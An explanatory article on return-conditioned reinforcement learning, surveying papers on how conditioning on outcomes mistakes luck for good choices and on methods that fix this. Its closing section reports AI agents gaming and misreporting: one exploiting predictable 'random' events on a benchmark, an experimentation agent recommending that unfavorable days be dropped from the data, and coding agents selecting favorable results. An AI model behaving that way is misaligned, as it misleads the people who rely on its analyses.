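*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests return conditioning in three games of chance. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In records of random play, a third of the runs that returned 1 came from this gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 takes it a third of the time and averages about −0.17.

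The second game is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except that, 20% of the time, it fails to block the rightmost column. The agent can win reliably by playing well, or it can try to win quickly by filling that column, which works only if the opponent fails to block it. Half of the recorded games came from a player that always tried the quick win. The third game is a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

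Paster and colleagues compared a decision transformer with their own method, ESPER, and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average return of each action and is deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare in the records. The highest possible score in each game is 1, and these are the best results for each method, averaged over three training runs:

| | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
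| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The 0.8 figure for Connect Four is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues also write that return conditioning can't get above 0.2 in that game, and a simpler network scored 0.24. In the game 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better when trained on all five million steps than when trained on 5% of the data.

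*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example much like the one above, in which a model passes up a sure 10 for a 1% chance of 100. Its first experiment used two slot-machine arms. The better arm pays 1 with probability 1 − p, but the recorded player pulled it only a fraction p of the time. The worse arm pays 1 with probability p, and the player pulled it the rest of the time. The two arms therefore produced the same number of wins, so a model asked for a win picks each arm half the time. With p = 0.1, it averages 0.5, while always pulling the better arm would average 0.9. After training on 1,000 pulls, Yang and colleagues' method came close to the best possible average for every p they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

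They also used FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The records came from a trained player whose moves they replaced with random ones 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. At 30%, their method and the decision transformer did about equally well. At 50%, their method was ahead however slippery the ice was, and at 70% the decision transformer did little better than a model that copied the records without regard to return. In simulated robot tasks with added noise, their method generally beat the decision transformer, and by more on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

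### Conditioning only on what the policy controls

The two papers share a repair, which is to replace the return with a label that reveals what the agent did but nothing about how chance events turned out. Knowing the label must leave the odds of the next event unchanged:

P(next event | history, label) = P(next event | history)

The label a policy conditions on should not change the odds of chance events, given the history up to and including the agent's latest action. A return of 10 fails this test, because a gamble wins one time in a hundred overall but always wins in runs that returned 10. The label "gambled" passes because, like the random fault in Armstrong's 2010 scheme, it is unrelated to the luck that decides the payoff.

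ESPER learns such labels in three steps:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into groups, while a second tries to predict the next state from the history and the group. The first network learns to make the groups useful for predicting actions but useless to the second.
2. ESPER calculates the average return of each group.
3. It trains a model to predict actions from the situation and this average.

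In the example, the gambles form a group with an average return of 0.1, and the safe runs form a group with an average return of 5. The highest return anyone can now request is 5, and the model responds to that request by taking the safe action.

Yang and colleagues instead condition directly on the label. They train a second network to predict the average return for each label, then sample many labels and use the one with the highest prediction. They prove that, with perfect training, the policy's real average return equals this prediction. They criticize ESPER for merging different kinds of behavior that have the same average return.

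They also found an error in an early version of Paster and colleagues' theorem. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices, and one group contains the runs "yes, yes" and "no, no". A policy that sees only the current situation will sometimes produce "yes, no", which isn't in the group. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem by requiring a policy that remembers its earlier choices.

The repair requires a reasonably accurate model of the environment, because without one the sorting network can't separate the effects of luck from those of the agent's choices. Paster and colleagues add that training two networks against each other can be unstable.

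### When copying successes is safe

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that copying the actions from successful runs never lowers the success rate, provided that the copying is exact and "success" is the real goal. If V is the recorded agents' chance of success from some situation, and Q(a) is their chance after act a, then copying successes raises the chance of success by at least this proportion:

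variance of Q(a) / V²

The variance is over the recorded agents' choices, so copying changes little if those choices made little difference to the outcome. For example, if two arms succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agents chose them equally often, copying raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

The theorem is consistent with the gamble example. Asking for 10 doubles the chance of getting 10, from 0.5% to 1%, but lowers the average return from 2.55 to 0.1. Russo's remedy is to label each run a success with a probability proportional to its return. A return of 5 then counts as a success half the time, and a return of 10 always does. When asked for a success, the model takes the safe act about 98% of the time, and its return averages about 4.9.

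Many developers instead count every run above some threshold as a success. Russo illustrates the risk with 100 arms. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 each average 0.5 but vary widely. A moderately high threshold identifies the reliable arm faster than Russo's proportional labels do, but a very high one favors the volatile arms and lowers the average reward.

Models can also go wrong by treating their own actions as evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trader who always profits because she knows which way a stock will move. A model that is trained on her trades but lacks her knowledge predicts a profit whether it buys or sells, much as the farmer's records seemed to link covered hay with rain.

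Their second example is a game of three rounds, in each of which a player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds score 1, and any sequence that starts with a heart scores 1 half the time. Among random players who win, two thirds started with a heart, so a model trained on their games and conditioned on winning usually starts with a heart too. If it started with a diamond, however, it would pick two more and always win. Its first choice is too cautious because it is based on how random players would play the remaining rounds, rather than how the model would.

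Retraining the model on its own wins reduces this problem. In the card game, its win rate rises from 2/3 to 3/4 after one round of retraining and to 5/6 after two. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, Douglas and colleagues' model, moving first, scored 0.7125 before retraining and 0.8325 after two rounds. Retraining does not help in the gamble example if the model is still conditioned on an outcome of 10, because all of its successes come from gambles it won.

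### Robots and language-model agents

Researchers still use return conditioning, but its limits are now well known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that return conditioning finds the best policy only under strong conditions, including a nearly deterministic environment and records that cover expert behavior. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, in a particular mathematical sense, the learned policies change only gradually as randomness enters a deterministic environment. The choice of return to request still matters, even when the environment is nearly deterministic. The gamble pays nothing 99% of the time, but requesting a return of 10 selects the other 1% of cases.

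Some successors address other weaknesses. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that helps a model combine the best parts of different runs. At each step, the method requests the highest return that any recorded run could have achieved from there. This works well in a deterministic environment, but in the gamble example it would request 10.

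Other recent methods condition on an estimate that averages over luck. *π∗0.6* (2025) presents a robot-control model whose input includes a separate network's estimate of whether an action is better than expected. *ExToken* (2026) describes the method, called RECAP, as first training that network and then training the model to imitate actions given the network's output. With accurate estimates, the safe act would count as better than the recorded average of 2.55 and the gamble as worse. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) similarly trains language-model agents using the probability of success given the history so far, rather than the probability of an action given success. In the gambling example, the probability of returning 10 after gambling is 1%, but the probability of having gambled given a return of 10 is 100%.

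Developers of language models often fine-tune them on their own successful answers, which Russo treats as the same technique. Writing text involves no outside luck, because each chosen word is added to the text, but luck matters when an agent uses unreliable tools or a grader makes mistakes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If a grader wrongly fails 10% of correct attempts, 57% of groups of eight correct attempts will have score differences caused only by grading errors.

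Sakib's remedy gives all the attempts in a group the same luck, so that the same tool calls fail in each. This is also a coupling, but the trainer uses it to cancel luck, and each attempt keeps its true odds. In tests on a small language model with faulty tools, it raised the final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points but missed the target for learning speed that Sakib had registered in advance. With grading errors, it made almost no difference to learning speed. *Look Back* (2026) finds that a related method can increase noise when luck causes little variation. To avoid this in one of its examples with groups of eight, the variation due to luck alone must be at least 2.5 times the variation due to luck that affects actions differently.

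### Has a trained system built its own coupling?

No trained system is known to have built its own coupling to exploit a conditional objective, but few experiments have given one the opportunity. Decision transformers copy recorded actions instead of searching for new plans, Hahm and colleagues built the link between a word and answer quality into their model themselves, and Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested their agents on lotteries.

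*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports a related case, in which an agent found a way to predict supposedly random events and matched its choices to them. This raised its actual score under an ordinary objective, without excluding bad cases from the average.

Selective reporting does leave out unfavorable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare versions of a product. In some sessions, it recommended removing data from unfavorable days. If a new version gains 10 on half of all days and nothing on the rest, dropping the bad days raises its reported average from 5 to 10, as the arm did for the coin. But the agent recommended this after seeing the results, to people who wanted positive ones, rather than setting up a mechanism beforehand. The company now audits completed sessions for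 such exclusions.

An agent's refusal to select favorable results in one setting poorly predicts what it will do in another. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading coding agents refused in one setting but selected favorable results in up to 100% of their analyses in another.
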